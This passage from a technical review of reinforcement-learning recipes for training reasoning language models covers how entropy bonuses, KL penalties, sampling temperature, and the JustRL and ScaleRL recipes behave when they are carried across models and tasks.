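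Melo and colleagues made one update per batch in their main experiments, so reused samples did not cause the collapses there. When they reused each batch two or five times, the standard clipping range of 0.2 did not prevent collapse. Tighter ranges made GRPO more stable but less accurate, and accuracy fell further as reuse increased.

CAPO's thresholds need tuning as well. Melo and colleagues chose them by hand, mostly by trying different orders of magnitude. Across the three methods they applied masking to, the best $\delta_H$ varied from 5e-4 to 1e-1 and the best $\delta_F$ from 1e-5 to 1e-3. CAPO makes the learning rate and batch size less critical, but someone who changes the loss has to tune both thresholds.

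## Entropy bonus, KL penalty and sampling temperature

Clipping limits how much the model can learn from one batch of rollouts, but over many batches the model can still become so predictable that its rollouts look alike, or so erratic that they ramble. The entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature all affect how predictable the rollouts are, and the right values depend on how hard the problems are for the model.

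### Entropy collapse and its opposite

Suppose a model partway through a solution has four plausible next tokens. The entropy of this choice is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

where π(v) is the probability of token v. The last column of the table measures how far the probabilities have moved from the starting model.

| State | Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | KL divergence from start |
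|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Collapsed | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Fully spread | 0.25 each | 1.39 | 0.12 |

If eight rollouts reach this point, the chance that at least one continues with the fourth token is 57% at the start and 8% after the collapse. If that token leads to a better method, the collapsed model will rarely find it.

Ordinary training tends to cause entropy collapse because the model samples likely tokens most often, so correct rollouts mostly reinforce tokens that were already likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had an entropy of 0.37 before training. Entropy fell to 0.015 when the model was trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and rose to 0.88 when it was trained only on tokens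 with zero or negative advantages.

Penalizing wrong answers can also sharpen the distribution. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a "squeezing effect", in which most of the probability taken from an unlikely token goes to the most likely one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A large update that penalizes the third changes them to 0.962, 0.033 and 0.005. The second token loses about half its probability even though it wasn't sampled. Penalizing the first token instead would spread the probabilities out. The model samples that token far more often, which may be why negative advantages raised entropy overall in Jin and colleagues' experiment.

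In runaway entropy, the model gives too much probability to tokens that make no sense in context. Small increases in that probability matter because the risk applies to every token. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the solution, about 61% of 500-token solutions will contain no such token. If the chance is 1%, fewer than 1% will.

When entropy grows out of control, response length often does too. *PEAR* (2025) reports that responses with higher average entropy were longer in every model family it examined. Hard problems could explain this correlation, but Cheng and colleagues also saw entropy and length rise sharply together during training on hard problems.

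### What each setting changes

The entropy bonus adds αH to the objective, where α is its coefficient. It favours unlikely tokens whether or not they lead to correct answers. In the collapsed example, a single correct rollout with an advantage of +1.73 pushes the first token's logit up about 400 times as strongly as a bonus with α = 0.001 pushes it down. But when the choice of token doesn't affect the answer, the pushes from correct and incorrect rollouts cancel out on average, while the bonus always pushes in the same direction.

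The KL penalty pulls the model towards the reference copy. It penalizes both the collapsed and the fully spread distributions in the table, whereas the entropy bonus favours the fully spread one. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty whenever they use an entropy bonus. The penalty preserves only as much variety as the reference copy had, so it cannot make a predictable starting model more exploratory.

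The sampling temperature T changes the rollouts without adding a term to the objective. The generator samples each token with probability

$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u \pi(u)^{1/T}}$$

In the collapsed example, a temperature of 1.4 raises the probability of each unlikely token from 1% to 3.4%. The model then samples these tokens more often, but training makes them more likely only if they lead to higher rewards.

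These settings interact because they affect the same probabilities. For example, if a high temperature helps the model find a rare solution, a strong KL penalty can stop the update from making that solution much more likely. An entropy bonus and a high temperature can together produce more randomness than either would alone.

How much a run's entropy needs correcting depends on its other settings. With four updates per batch and the usual clipping range, Jin and colleagues' model ended at an entropy of 0.018. It ended at 0.118 with one update per batch, and at 0.54, above where it started, with four updates and DAPO's higher upper clipping bound. An entropy bonus that suits the first run could make entropy grow out of control in the third. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian found that entropy also fell faster at a higher learning rate.

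### Whether accuracy costs entropy

If a model can gain accuracy only by losing entropy, the entropy it starts with limits how much it can improve. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed a formula for this trade:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

R is the score on a test, H is the model's average entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, the score is 0.16 when H = 1, 0.37 when H = 0.5, and 0.50 when H = 0. The score cannot rise above b − a, because entropy cannot fall below zero.

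Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in score.

They trace the loss of entropy to a covariance. For a small update that changes the logits by Δz,

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

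Entropy falls when an update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. A small share of tokens accounts for most of this covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov method leaves some of these high-covariance tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty only to high-covariance tokens.

veRL's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the two methods, lists average scores on seven mathematics tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, Clip-Cov scored 40.4% and KL-Cov 40.6%, against 38.6% for GRPO. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 50.3% and 52.2%, against 45.8%. The same remedies gained two to three times as many points on the larger model.

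The formula describes runs without entropy control. Later experiments show that accuracy can rise without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus that switches on whenever entropy falls below a target, which they set to the model's starting entropy of 0.37. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, while entropy first dropped sharply and then returned to near the target.

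But preserving entropy did little for average accuracy. GRPO without the bonus reached 45.0% with an entropy of only 0.018. Across the 19 variants that Jin and colleagues trained, final entropy varied by a factor of 60, but average accuracy ranged only from 42.2% to 45.7%. The two best variants ended with entropies of 0.187 and 0.017. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov scored 45.0% and 43.5%, so their advantage over GRPO did not reappear on this model.

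On all five mathematics tests, higher entropy went with a higher chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, with rank correlations from 0.13 to 0.59. Clip-Cov scored highest on this measure, at 75.8% compared with 71.3% for GRPO. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy over the 64 attempts varied by test, with −0.89 on a coding test and +0.63 on an instruction-following test. Someone who plans to sample many answers and keep the best therefore has more reason to keep entropy high than someone who will use only one.

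*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training objectives on 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, with one seed each. The ranking by accuracy did not follow the ranking by entropy at either size. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models solved 61% and 71% of the MATH500 problems.

Part of the explanation is that wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones. Yu and colleagues write average entropy as

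$$H = p\,H_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where p is the share of correct responses. Suppose correct responses have an average entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4. If p rises from 30% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.34 to 0.26, although neither kind of response has become less varied. A trainer that raises the bonus in response to this drop would be correcting a side effect of success.

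The experiment also suggests that a remedy may not transfer between model sizes. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model, but on the 7-billion-parameter model its MATH500 score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every rollout then failed, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. Each size was run with only one seed, so it is unclear whether model size or chance caused the failure.

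### Choosing the size of the entropy bonus

A fixed entropy bonus is hard to set because, as Jin and colleagues report, a large coefficient makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. They used an adaptive bonus from the developers of Skywork Open Reasoner 1, an open reasoning model. It raises the coefficient while entropy is below a target and lowers it otherwise, so the user chooses the target instead of the coefficient.

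The target entropy can also matter. A target of 0.2 gave an average accuracy of 43.1%, compared with 45.4% for a target of 0.37. These are single runs, but the gap is larger than the seed noise other studies report for averages over several tests. The better target was this model's own starting entropy, which users would have to measure again for every new model.

An entropy bonus can also keep the model from exploiting what it has learned. Lian found that adding one to PPO lowered accuracy in runs of 520 steps. The extra exploration might have helped in a longer run.

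### The same model on easy and hard problems

Before their batch-size experiments, Cheng and colleagues tested whether to use entropy and KL terms. Using both gave the highest reward on the Easy set, where 30% to 60% of attempts were correct at the start. On the Hard set, where at most one in 16 attempts was correct at the start, they destabilized training, and removing them gave a higher reward.

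Cheng and colleagues explain that training on easy problems risks entropy collapse, because the model finds correct answers quickly and keeps reinforcing them. On hard problems, the updates push strongly towards rare successes, and an entropy bonus can then make entropy and response length explode. A KL penalty can delay or prevent this, but they found it usually unnecessary when training was already stable.

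Adam may contribute to the instability. With groups of 8, at most 6% of groups from the Easy set would initially have identical rewards, compared with at least 60% from the Hard set. Those groups add nothing to the reward part of the gradient, but the entropy bonus still acts on their tokens. Adam then scales up the combined gradient, so the bonus accounts for a larger share of each step. An entropy coefficient with a negligible effect on easy problems could therefore dominate the updates on hard ones.

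One result fits this explanation. When Cheng and colleagues applied the two terms only to groups with mixed rewards, training on the Hard set became less unstable. The reward was still lower than in training without the terms, so groups without mixed rewards cannot be the whole cause.

This is direct evidence that a setting can help on one dataset and harm on another, even with the same model. It also makes copying settings between models risky, because a dataset that is hard for a 1-billion-parameter model may be easy for one with 30 billion. Difficulty can also change within a run, as the model learns and problems become easier. On mixtures of easy and hard problems, Cheng and colleagues found training most stable without either term.

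### The conflict over the KL coefficient

Published accounts disagree about how much the KL coefficient β matters. Chen, Xiao and colleagues varied it from 0.0005 to 0.005 and saw no clear difference. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, describe reinforcement learning as sensitive to β and report little progress without precise values. Lian found that accuracy peaked at intermediate values. Both Lian and Qiu's group used Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

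| Study | Model and task | Values of β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Xiao and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.0005 to 0.005 | no clear difference |
| Qiu and colleagues | seven Qwen and Llama models, Countdown | 0.001 and 0.005 | best value differs between models |
| *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | up to 0.04 | best at 0.0075 and 0.01, much worse at 0.04 |
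| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, short answers | 0, and 0.01 to 1.0 | some nonsense answers at 0 and 0.01 |

The different ranges of β tested could explain why the first and third rows disagree. Lian saw the sharp loss at 0.04, eight times the highest value that Chen, Xiao and colleagues tried, and his best values were also above their range. Reducing β below 0.0075 did not improve accuracy in his runs. Performance may vary little at small values and fall once the penalty is strong enough to prevent learning. In the web-agent experiment in the learning-rate section, a coefficient of 0.05 prevented both collapse and any visible improvement, which fits this pattern.

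A difference in the range of β tested cannot explain the disagreement with Qiu and colleagues, because both of their Countdown values fall within the range where Chen, Xiao and colleagues saw little effect. But Qiu and colleagues' evidence for sensitivity to β is weak. They tested each value with learning rates of 1e-6 and 1e-5, and their table marks only the best combination for each model. With GRPO, five of the seven models did best at β = 0.001 and two at 0.005. Without scores for the other combinations, the table doesn't show how much the choice of β mattered. Much of the sensitivity could also come from the tenfold difference in learning rate.

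The task may still matter. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially solved only 0.7% of Countdown problems, so about 95% of groups of 8 would contain no correct answer. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that added terms have more influence when successes are this rare. A controlled test would vary β alone on GSM8K and Countdown, with the same model and learning rate.

The reward is the best explanation for the result in the last row, where Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the length of a short correct answer, without checking whether the answer was right. With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced meaningless symbols of about the right length. Higher β values prevented this by keeping the model close to ordinary language. A program that checks mathematics answers gives no reward for nonsense, so the penalty is less needed to prevent it.

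Verifiable rewards can also leave similar gaps. Lian's GRPO models wrote shorter answers when β was small, sometimes with no reasoning at all, and still earned a reward. He attributes this to GRPO's averaging over each response, which favours short answers, and found that a larger reward for following the required format also countered the problem. Someone who copies a low β from another recipe may therefore also need to copy that recipe's reward and averaging method.

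The need for a KL penalty can also depend on group size. When Lian trained a model with DAPO using two rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, it performed poorly and drifted far from its starting point. Lian suggests a larger KL coefficient β to stabilize training with small groups.

A KL coefficient (β) of 0.04 transferred poorly. *DeepSeekMath* used it for a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 rollouts per prompt, but it substantially reduced accuracy in Lian's 1.5-billion-parameter runs. With a reliable checker, a β of zero to 0.005 looks like a safer starting point, although it may need to be higher if the rollout group is small or the model can exploit the reward.

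### Why one temperature does not suit every model

Raising the temperature increases entropy much more in a predictable model than in a varied one. In the four-token example, going from 1.0 to 1.4 raises the entropy of the collapsed distribution from 0.17 to 0.44, but that of the starting distribution only from 1.28 to 1.33. Models also differ in entropy before training. Jin and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B began at 0.37, while the OLMo-2 model from the learning-rate sweep began at 0.72. POLARIS, an open recipe for training reasoning models, sets the temperature separately for each model.

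Higher temperatures also make derailing tokens more likely. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% and ten derailing tokens split the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.4, their combined probability rises to 1.4%. If every position had these probabilities, the chance that a 500-token response avoids all derailing tokens would fall from 61% to about 0.1%. The effect is less extreme in real text, where many positions have several sensible choices. Still, a temperature that works for short answers may be too high for long ones.

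Many trainers limit this risk with top-p sampling, which samples from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Yu and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.0 with a threshold of 95%. In the collapsed example, the first token reaches that threshold alone, so the model can't sample any other. A temperature of 1.4 would lower that token's probability to 90%, and the model could then sample others. Copying a paper's temperature without its top-p threshold can therefore change how much the model explores.

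Many hyperparameter searches omit temperature. Chen, Xiao and colleagues left it out of theirs, and Huo and colleagues kept it at 1.0 throughout.

Huo and colleagues' results nevertheless show that the same sampling settings can lead to different amounts of exploration. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per prompt, and measured the share of 150 competition problems that each model solved at least once in 128 attempts. With 3,000 training problems, this share fell from 40.0% to 36.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but rose from 34.7% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The changes were in the same directions with 5,000 and 10,000 training problems.

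Huo and colleagues suspect that the smaller model started with a sharper distribution, which training then sharpened further. If so, a higher temperature might have helped it, but the experiment tested only one temperature and so cannot show this. A useful test would train both models at several temperatures and evaluate them all at the same one, so that differences in sampling at evaluation would not be mistaken for differences in what the models had learned.

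## Fixed recipes carried to other models: JustRL and ScaleRL

Someone who copies a recipe takes all of its settings at once, so tests of single settings only partly predict how well it will work. Two research groups have each used a complete recipe on different models without retuning it. He et al. trained two small models with the same settings, in a recipe they call JustRL, and argue that much of the scheduling and tuning in rival recipes may be unnecessary. Khatri et al. built ScaleRL from components they had tested separately on one model, then applied it to a larger model and to a mixture of mathematics and code.

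| Setting | JustRL | ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | GRPO, clipping range 0.8 to 1.28 | CISPO |
| Learning rate | 1e-6, constant | 5e-7, constant after 100 warm-up steps |
| Prompts × rollouts | 256 × 8, split into four updates | 48 × 16 in one update |
| Response limit | 15,000 tokens | 14,000 tokens, with a forced ending |
| Age of the samples | up to 3 updates | up to 8 updates |
| KL penalty, entropy bonus | none | none |
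| Groups with identical rewards | keeps them | leaves them out of the loss |
| Problems the model solves 90% of the time | keeps them | drops them from later passes |
| Training problems | about 17,000 | about 52,000 |

Both recipes omit the KL penalty and the entropy bonus and have similar length limits, but most of their other values differ. Neither group tried the other's values on its own model, so the results don't show which recipe is better.

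### JustRL on two small models

JustRL uses veRL's implementation of GRPO with a temperature of 1.0. It trains on problems from DAPO-Math-17k and computes rewards with DAPO's answer checker, which applies simple rules instead of using a symbolic algebra program. All settings stay fixed throughout training. JustRL takes their values from common practice and counts the raised upper clipping bound as part of the baseline.

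He and colleagues started from two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepScaleR and ProRL also used, and NVIDIA's stronger OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B. The first run lasted 4,380 steps and the second 3,440, and each took about 15 days on 32 GPUs. The table compares the resulting models with ProRL-V2 and QuestA, which adds partial solutions to the training problems as hints. These were the best earlier models from the same starting points for which He and colleagues had full results. Scores are percentages, averaged over 4 answers per problem for MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, and over 32 for the other tests.

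| Test | DeepSeek model | ProRL-V2 | JustRL | Nemotron model | QuestA | JustRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.90 | 51.87 | 52.60 | 58.75 | 71.56 | 69.69 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.40 | 35.73 | 38.75 | 48.44 | 62.08 | 62.92 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.82 | 88.75 | 91.02 | 90.55 | 93.44 | 96.02 |
| MATH-500 | 84.90 | 92.00 | 91.65 | 92.40 | 92.95 | 94.15 |
| Minerva | 34.65 | 49.03 | 51.47 | 26.93 | 32.08 | 30.24 |
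| OlympiadBench | 45.95 | 67.84 | 67.99 | 71.70 | 72.28 | 76.59 |
| HMMT 2025 | 13.44 | 19.38 | 21.98 | 30.10 | 40.94 | 40.63 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 30.94 | 47.29 | 52.71 | 61.67 | 67.50 | 66.88 |
| CMIMC 2025 | 12.89 | 25.86 | 25.63 | 30.08 | 41.48 | 41.72 |
| Average | 37.65 | 53.08 | 54.87 | 56.74 | 63.81 | 64.32 |

The gains over the starting models, 17.2 and 7.6 points on average, are far too large to be noise. JustRL's leads over competing models are less certain. In the seed experiments described earlier, two single runs had to differ by about 1.1 points on a six-test average for chance to be an unlikely explanation. JustRL's 1.8-point lead over ProRL-V2 exceeds that rough threshold, but its 0.5-point lead over QuestA does not. Almost all of the lead over QuestA comes from OlympiadBench, one of the nine tests.

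JustRL emphasizes how smoothly the DeepSeek run went. The model's average response length fell from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 within 1,000 steps, without a length penalty. Entropy fluctuated between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training, with no lasting trend.

The improvement eventually stopped. In their version for the ICLR 2026 blog track, He and colleagues report three later checkpoints, at steps 4,520, 4,720 and 4,860, which averaged 54.43, 54.27 and 54.62. The headline figure of 54.87 is therefore the highest of four, and the mean of the four is 54.55, still 1.5 points above ProRL-V2. He and colleagues say the plateau may be this model's ceiling without further techniques, or may only mean that it needs more training. The model may also have little left to learn from its training problems, since by step 4,380 it had seen each one about 66 times and written more than 500 answers to it.

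### Two additions that lowered the score

He and colleagues also trained two modified versions of the DeepSeek run for more than 3,000 steps each. The first adds DAPO's length penalty over the last 4,000 tokens before the limit. The second adds the same penalty and uses DeepScaleR's answer checker, which recognizes more correct answers written in an unexpected form.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Entropy |
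|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 55% | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| With the length penalty | plateau at 50% | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| With the penalty and the permissive checker | plateau at 45% | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The scores separated only after about 2,000 steps, so both additions would have looked harmless in a shorter test. All three versions ended with responses of about 3,500 to 4,500 tokens. The penalty made responses shorten sooner, and He and colleagues think this forced the model into short answers before it had explored enough.

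Their explanation fits the drop in entropy, but the drop may be a side effect, because Jin and colleagues' models differed sixtyfold in final entropy but little in average accuracy. For the permissive checker, He and colleagues suggest that requiring a strict answer format pushes the model to reason more precisely. They didn't test this or run the checker without the penalty, so the checker's separate effect is unknown.

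The size of the losses is also uncertain, because each version ran only once. The JustRL paper gives three different AIME 2024 figures for the unmodified run: 58% at the end of the training curve, 55% in the comparison above and 52.6% in the final evaluation. A loss of five points is close to that spread, while a loss of ten is harder to attribute to chance.

These experiments are the only direct evidence of how sensitive JustRL is, and they suggest it is rather sensitive. Both additions came from successful recipes for similar models, and both versions that used them did worse. He et al. call the recipe a "delicate balance", which is hard to reconcile with their also calling it robust.

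### How much transfer the two runs show

JustRL tested no other learning rate, batch size, group size, clipping range or temperature on either model. Its runs therefore support only the weakest of the three meanings of "tuning-free" set out at the start, that one set of values can be adequate for both models.

The values also drew on some of other people's tuning, because by late 2025 "common practice" for a model of this kind already reflected a good deal of trial and error on the same DeepSeek model. Six of the earlier projects that He and colleagues list, including DeepScaleR, FastCuRL and BroRL, had trained that model, and several of them had tuned their hyperparameters.

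The two starting models are also fairly similar. Both have 1.5 billion parameters, and both had learned from larger models to write long solutions before reinforcement learning began. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek built its model on Qwen2.5 and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B probably descends from the Qwen2.5 family too.

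The two models did start at different skill levels, solving 30% and 59% of AIME 2024 problems. The recipe worked at both levels without an entropy bonus, which is useful to know because Cheng and colleagues found that such a bonus can help on easy problems and destabilize training on hard ones.

JustRL makes four updates from each batch and relies on the higher clipping bound to keep entropy from collapsing. NVIDIA's *Training Math Reasoning Model with Reinforcement Learning* describes GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model that also made more than one update per batch and raised the upper bound, but entropy collapsed after 150 steps and the KL loss exploded, so NVIDIA switched to one update per batch. Other settings may explain the different outcomes, but the higher bound evidently doesn't make repeated updates safe for every model.

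The JustRL paper acknowledges most of these limits. It says that its results cover only mathematics and models of 1.5 billion parameters, that its experiments don't show whether the hyperparameters, the data or the checker made the recipe work, and that longer runs might need additional techniques. It also warns that smaller groups may not have enough compute. It recommends starting with a simple recipe and adding techniques only if it fails, advice that can hold even if the recipe doesn't work everywhere.

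### The claim of half the compute

According to He and colleagues, JustRL matched competing methods with half the compute. They estimate the compute for each run in tokens by multiplying the number of steps, the prompts per step, the rollouts per prompt and the maximum length. For the DeepSeek run, this gives 4,380 × 256 × 8 × 16,000, or 144 billion tokens. ProRL and QuestA discard groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, then sample replacements. He and colleagues assume that this removes half of all samples, so they double their estimates for those two methods.

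| Model | Responses trained on | Published budget (billion tokens) | Budget without the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.8 million | 2.2 | 22 |
| ProRL-V2, including ProRL | 16.4 million | 280 | 138 |
| JustRL, DeepSeek model | 9.0 million | 140 | 144 |
| QuestA | 4.1 million | 260 | 131 |
| JustRL, Nemotron model | 7.0 million | 110 | 113 |

Without the doubling, ProRL-V2's budget is slightly smaller than JustRL's, and QuestA's is only 16% larger. He and colleagues mention that the budgets would then be comparable. Their assumption that half the responses are discarded is reasonable, though, and may be an underestimate for ProRL, since *BroRL* measured only 41% usable responses in groups of 16.

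Counting every response at its maximum length probably overstates JustRL's token count more than ProRL-V2's. JustRL's responses averaged 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for most of the DeepSeek run, so the model generated about 40 billion tokens rather than 144 billion. ProRL-V2 spent most of its training under a limit of 8,000 tokens, so its average was probably closer to the maximum. JustRL trained on 55% as many responses as ProRL-V2, which supports the claim, but on 1.7 times as many as QuestA.

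The comparison with ProRL-V2 is also uneven because JustRL trained only on mathematics, while ProRL, as Khatri and colleagues point out, trained on a mix of reasoning tasks. Some of ProRL's compute therefore went into abilities that the nine mathematics tests don't measure.

DeepScaleR's published budget looks like a slip. The formula printed beside it is

$$(1040\times 8\text{k} + 480\times 16\text{k} + 230\times 24\text{k})\times 128\times 8$$

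which comes to 22 billion tokens, ten times the printed result. The formula also assumes 8 rollouts throughout, whereas DeepScaleR's model card gives 16 from the second stage onwards, which would bring the total to about 36 billion. JustRL therefore used about four times DeepScaleR's budget, not 65 times, for an average score ten points higher.

### JustRL's recipe on MiniCPM models

In a more demanding test in 2026, the MiniCPM RL Team used JustRL's GRPO recipe as the baseline in *JustRL II*. The starting model, an early version of MiniCPM5-2B, has a Llama-style architecture and could already write very long solutions. The team kept 8 rollouts per prompt but raised the length limit to 128,000 tokens, replaced groups in which every rollout received the same reward, and merged three datasets into a set of about 100,000 problems.

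Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 61% to 74% in the first 150 steps, then did not improve over the next 250. Average response length grew from about 30,000 tokens to about 50,000 by step 200, whereas responses got shorter in the original JustRL run. The share of responses that hit the length limit rose from about 1% to between 6% and 8%, and more of them repeated themselves.

Throughout the run, every response received the same reward in 55% to 70% of the sampled groups, so the trainer had to sample two to three groups for each one it could use. Many of the problems were probably too easy. The team later removed problems that the starting model solved in all eight attempts and those with unreliable answers, leaving 32,412, according to OpenBMB's *JustRL-II-base-model*, the page for the starting checkpoint.

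The team's own method keeps GRPO's groups but adds a critic, so that tokens in the same response can have different advantages. It also penalizes responses near the length limit. This version reached 81% by step 334.

The run shows how far an adequate recipe can fall short, which the original JustRL runs could not show. A gain of 13 points would look like a successful transfer on its own, but the same starting model could gain at least 20. Some of the difference may come from the data. The team says the two runs used the same data and compute, but it also says the baseline trained on the original 100,000 problems, while the full method includes the cleaning. The baseline also differed from JustRL in length limit, data and sampling, so its plateau can't be attributed to any one of the copied values.

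OpenBMB, which publishes the MiniCPM models, has moved away from the fixed recipe in its releases. In May 2026, He and colleagues announced in their project log that MiniCPM5-1B had adopted JustRL. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, the model's documentation, describes the reasoning stage as "inspired by" the recipe and using JustRL's dataset. But that stage adds a two-stage length schedule to reduce overlong responses, and training in a single stage was one of JustRL's defining features. Reinforcement learning and a later distillation stage together raised the average score by 16 points, but the documentation gives no separate figure for the part that resembles JustRL.

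OpenBMB reports training its next model, *MiniCPM5-2B*, with the critic-based method from *JustRL II*, and credits the method with much more stable training. This sequence follows quite closely He and colleagues' advice to start with the simple recipe, find where it fails and add something for that failure. It also means that the recipe did not stay fixed when it moved to new models.

### ScaleRL's components under test

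Khatri and colleagues started with more components and then tested whether each was needed. They applied reinforcement learning to an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on about 32 billion tokens of supervised reasoning examples. Besides the settings in the opening table, ScaleRL uses a reward of +1 or −1 and a weight decay of 0.01. It also sets δ in Adam's formula to 1e-15, far below the usual value, so that very small gradients still produce updates.

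In each leave-one-out run, they replaced one component and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 8,000 hours and used the second half to check the forecast.

| Component | ScaleRL | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | CISPO | DAPO's clipped loss |
| Generation and training | PipelineRL | PPO-off-policy with k = 8 |
| Final layer | FP32 | lower precision |
| Scaling of advantages | standard deviation of the batch | standard deviation of the group |
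| Averaging of the loss | by prompt | by response |
| Groups with identical rewards | left out | kept |
| Length control | forced ending | length penalty |

In every case, the asymptote stayed within the 0.02 margin. To compare efficiency, Khatri and colleagues set all the curves to their average asymptote and refitted the exponent B. ScaleRL had the highest B, though some of the smaller differences may be noise.

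Replacing one component at a time cannot show how many could be removed together. On the original baseline, the FP32 layer alone raised the asymptote by 0.09, and changing the loss also produced a large gain. Each may seem dispensable in the finished recipe because another component now prevents the same problem. A run without both would help test this, but the reported experiments don't include one.

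The reported ScaleRL comparisons also do not vary the learning rate, warm-up or weight decay, even though Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. For those settings, ScaleRL, like JustRL, shows only that the chosen values worked.

### Other laboratories' recipes on the same model

Khatri and colleagues also ran approximations of four published recipes on their 8-billion-parameter model. These experiments test how a recipe performs on a model other than the one its developers designed it for.

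The version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, with a clipping range of 0.2, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more responses hit the length limit. The versions of DAPO, Mistral's Magistral recipe and the *MiniMax-M1* recipe all had lower predicted ceilings than ScaleRL's 0.61, but the MiniMax version kept following its predicted curve when training continued. It already used CISPO and an FP32 final layer.

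Khatri and colleagues did not reproduce the competing recipes exactly, and some of their changes helped those recipes. For DAPO, they used an upper clipping value of 0.26, which had done well in their own sweep, instead of the published 0.28. They also gave DAPO and MiniMax larger batches of 1,280 responses to make up for groups with identical rewards.

ScaleRL's own baseline is the most useful comparison with JustRL. It also used GRPO with a raised upper clipping bound, a constant learning rate and no KL penalty, yet it broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, while JustRL's run stayed stable for 4,380 steps. The baseline's samples could be up to eight updates old, which may have contributed, but truncation may explain much of the difference. More than 10% of the baseline's responses were hitting the length limit when it failed, whereas JustRL's responses shrank to about a third of their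 limit. The *JustRL II* baseline falls between the two, since 6% to 8% of its responses were truncated and it plateaued instead of collapsing. The stability of a plain recipe therefore seems to depend on how long the model's responses become during training, which is hard to know in advance.

### ScaleRL at larger scale

For the 100,000-GPU-hour run, Khatri and colleagues kept the recipe but raised the batch size from 768 to 2,048. The run lasted 7,400 steps, and its performance ceiling was close to the forecast.

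The forecast came from the first half of the same run, so its success is stronger evidence for the curve than for fixed settings. A forecast from the earlier runs with a batch of 768 would have put the ceiling at 0.61, which is too low, because changing the batch changed the ceiling. Predicting a large run this way requires completing a substantial part of that run with its final settings.

The test on Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token, is closer to real transfer. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and training continued along that curve to 45,000. Scout's asymptote was 0.710, against 0.610 for the smaller model, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

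Scout's higher score is weak evidence that the settings suit it, because Scout started as a more capable model. Its stable training is stronger evidence, because several runs on Scout with a different loss, GSPO, diverged and could not be recovered. But without a search on Scout, ScaleRL's values are known only to be adequate there, and a different learning rate might have raised the asymptote further.

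To test a second task, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding problems together.

| Run | Asymptote | GPU-hours to half the gain | Exponent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics alone | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Joint run, mathematics | 0.595 | 2,896 | 2.05 |
| Joint run, code | 0.615 | 1,675 | 1.09 |

Adding code changed the predicted ceiling for mathematics by no more than the error margin. Code reached half of its gain sooner than mathematics did but then approached its ceiling more slowly. By 16,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curves put code at 92% of its eventual gain and mathematics at 97%, so a stopping point chosen for mathematics would cut off more of the improvement in code. Khatri and colleagues call these results preliminary and tried only one mixture.

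### The argument against defaults

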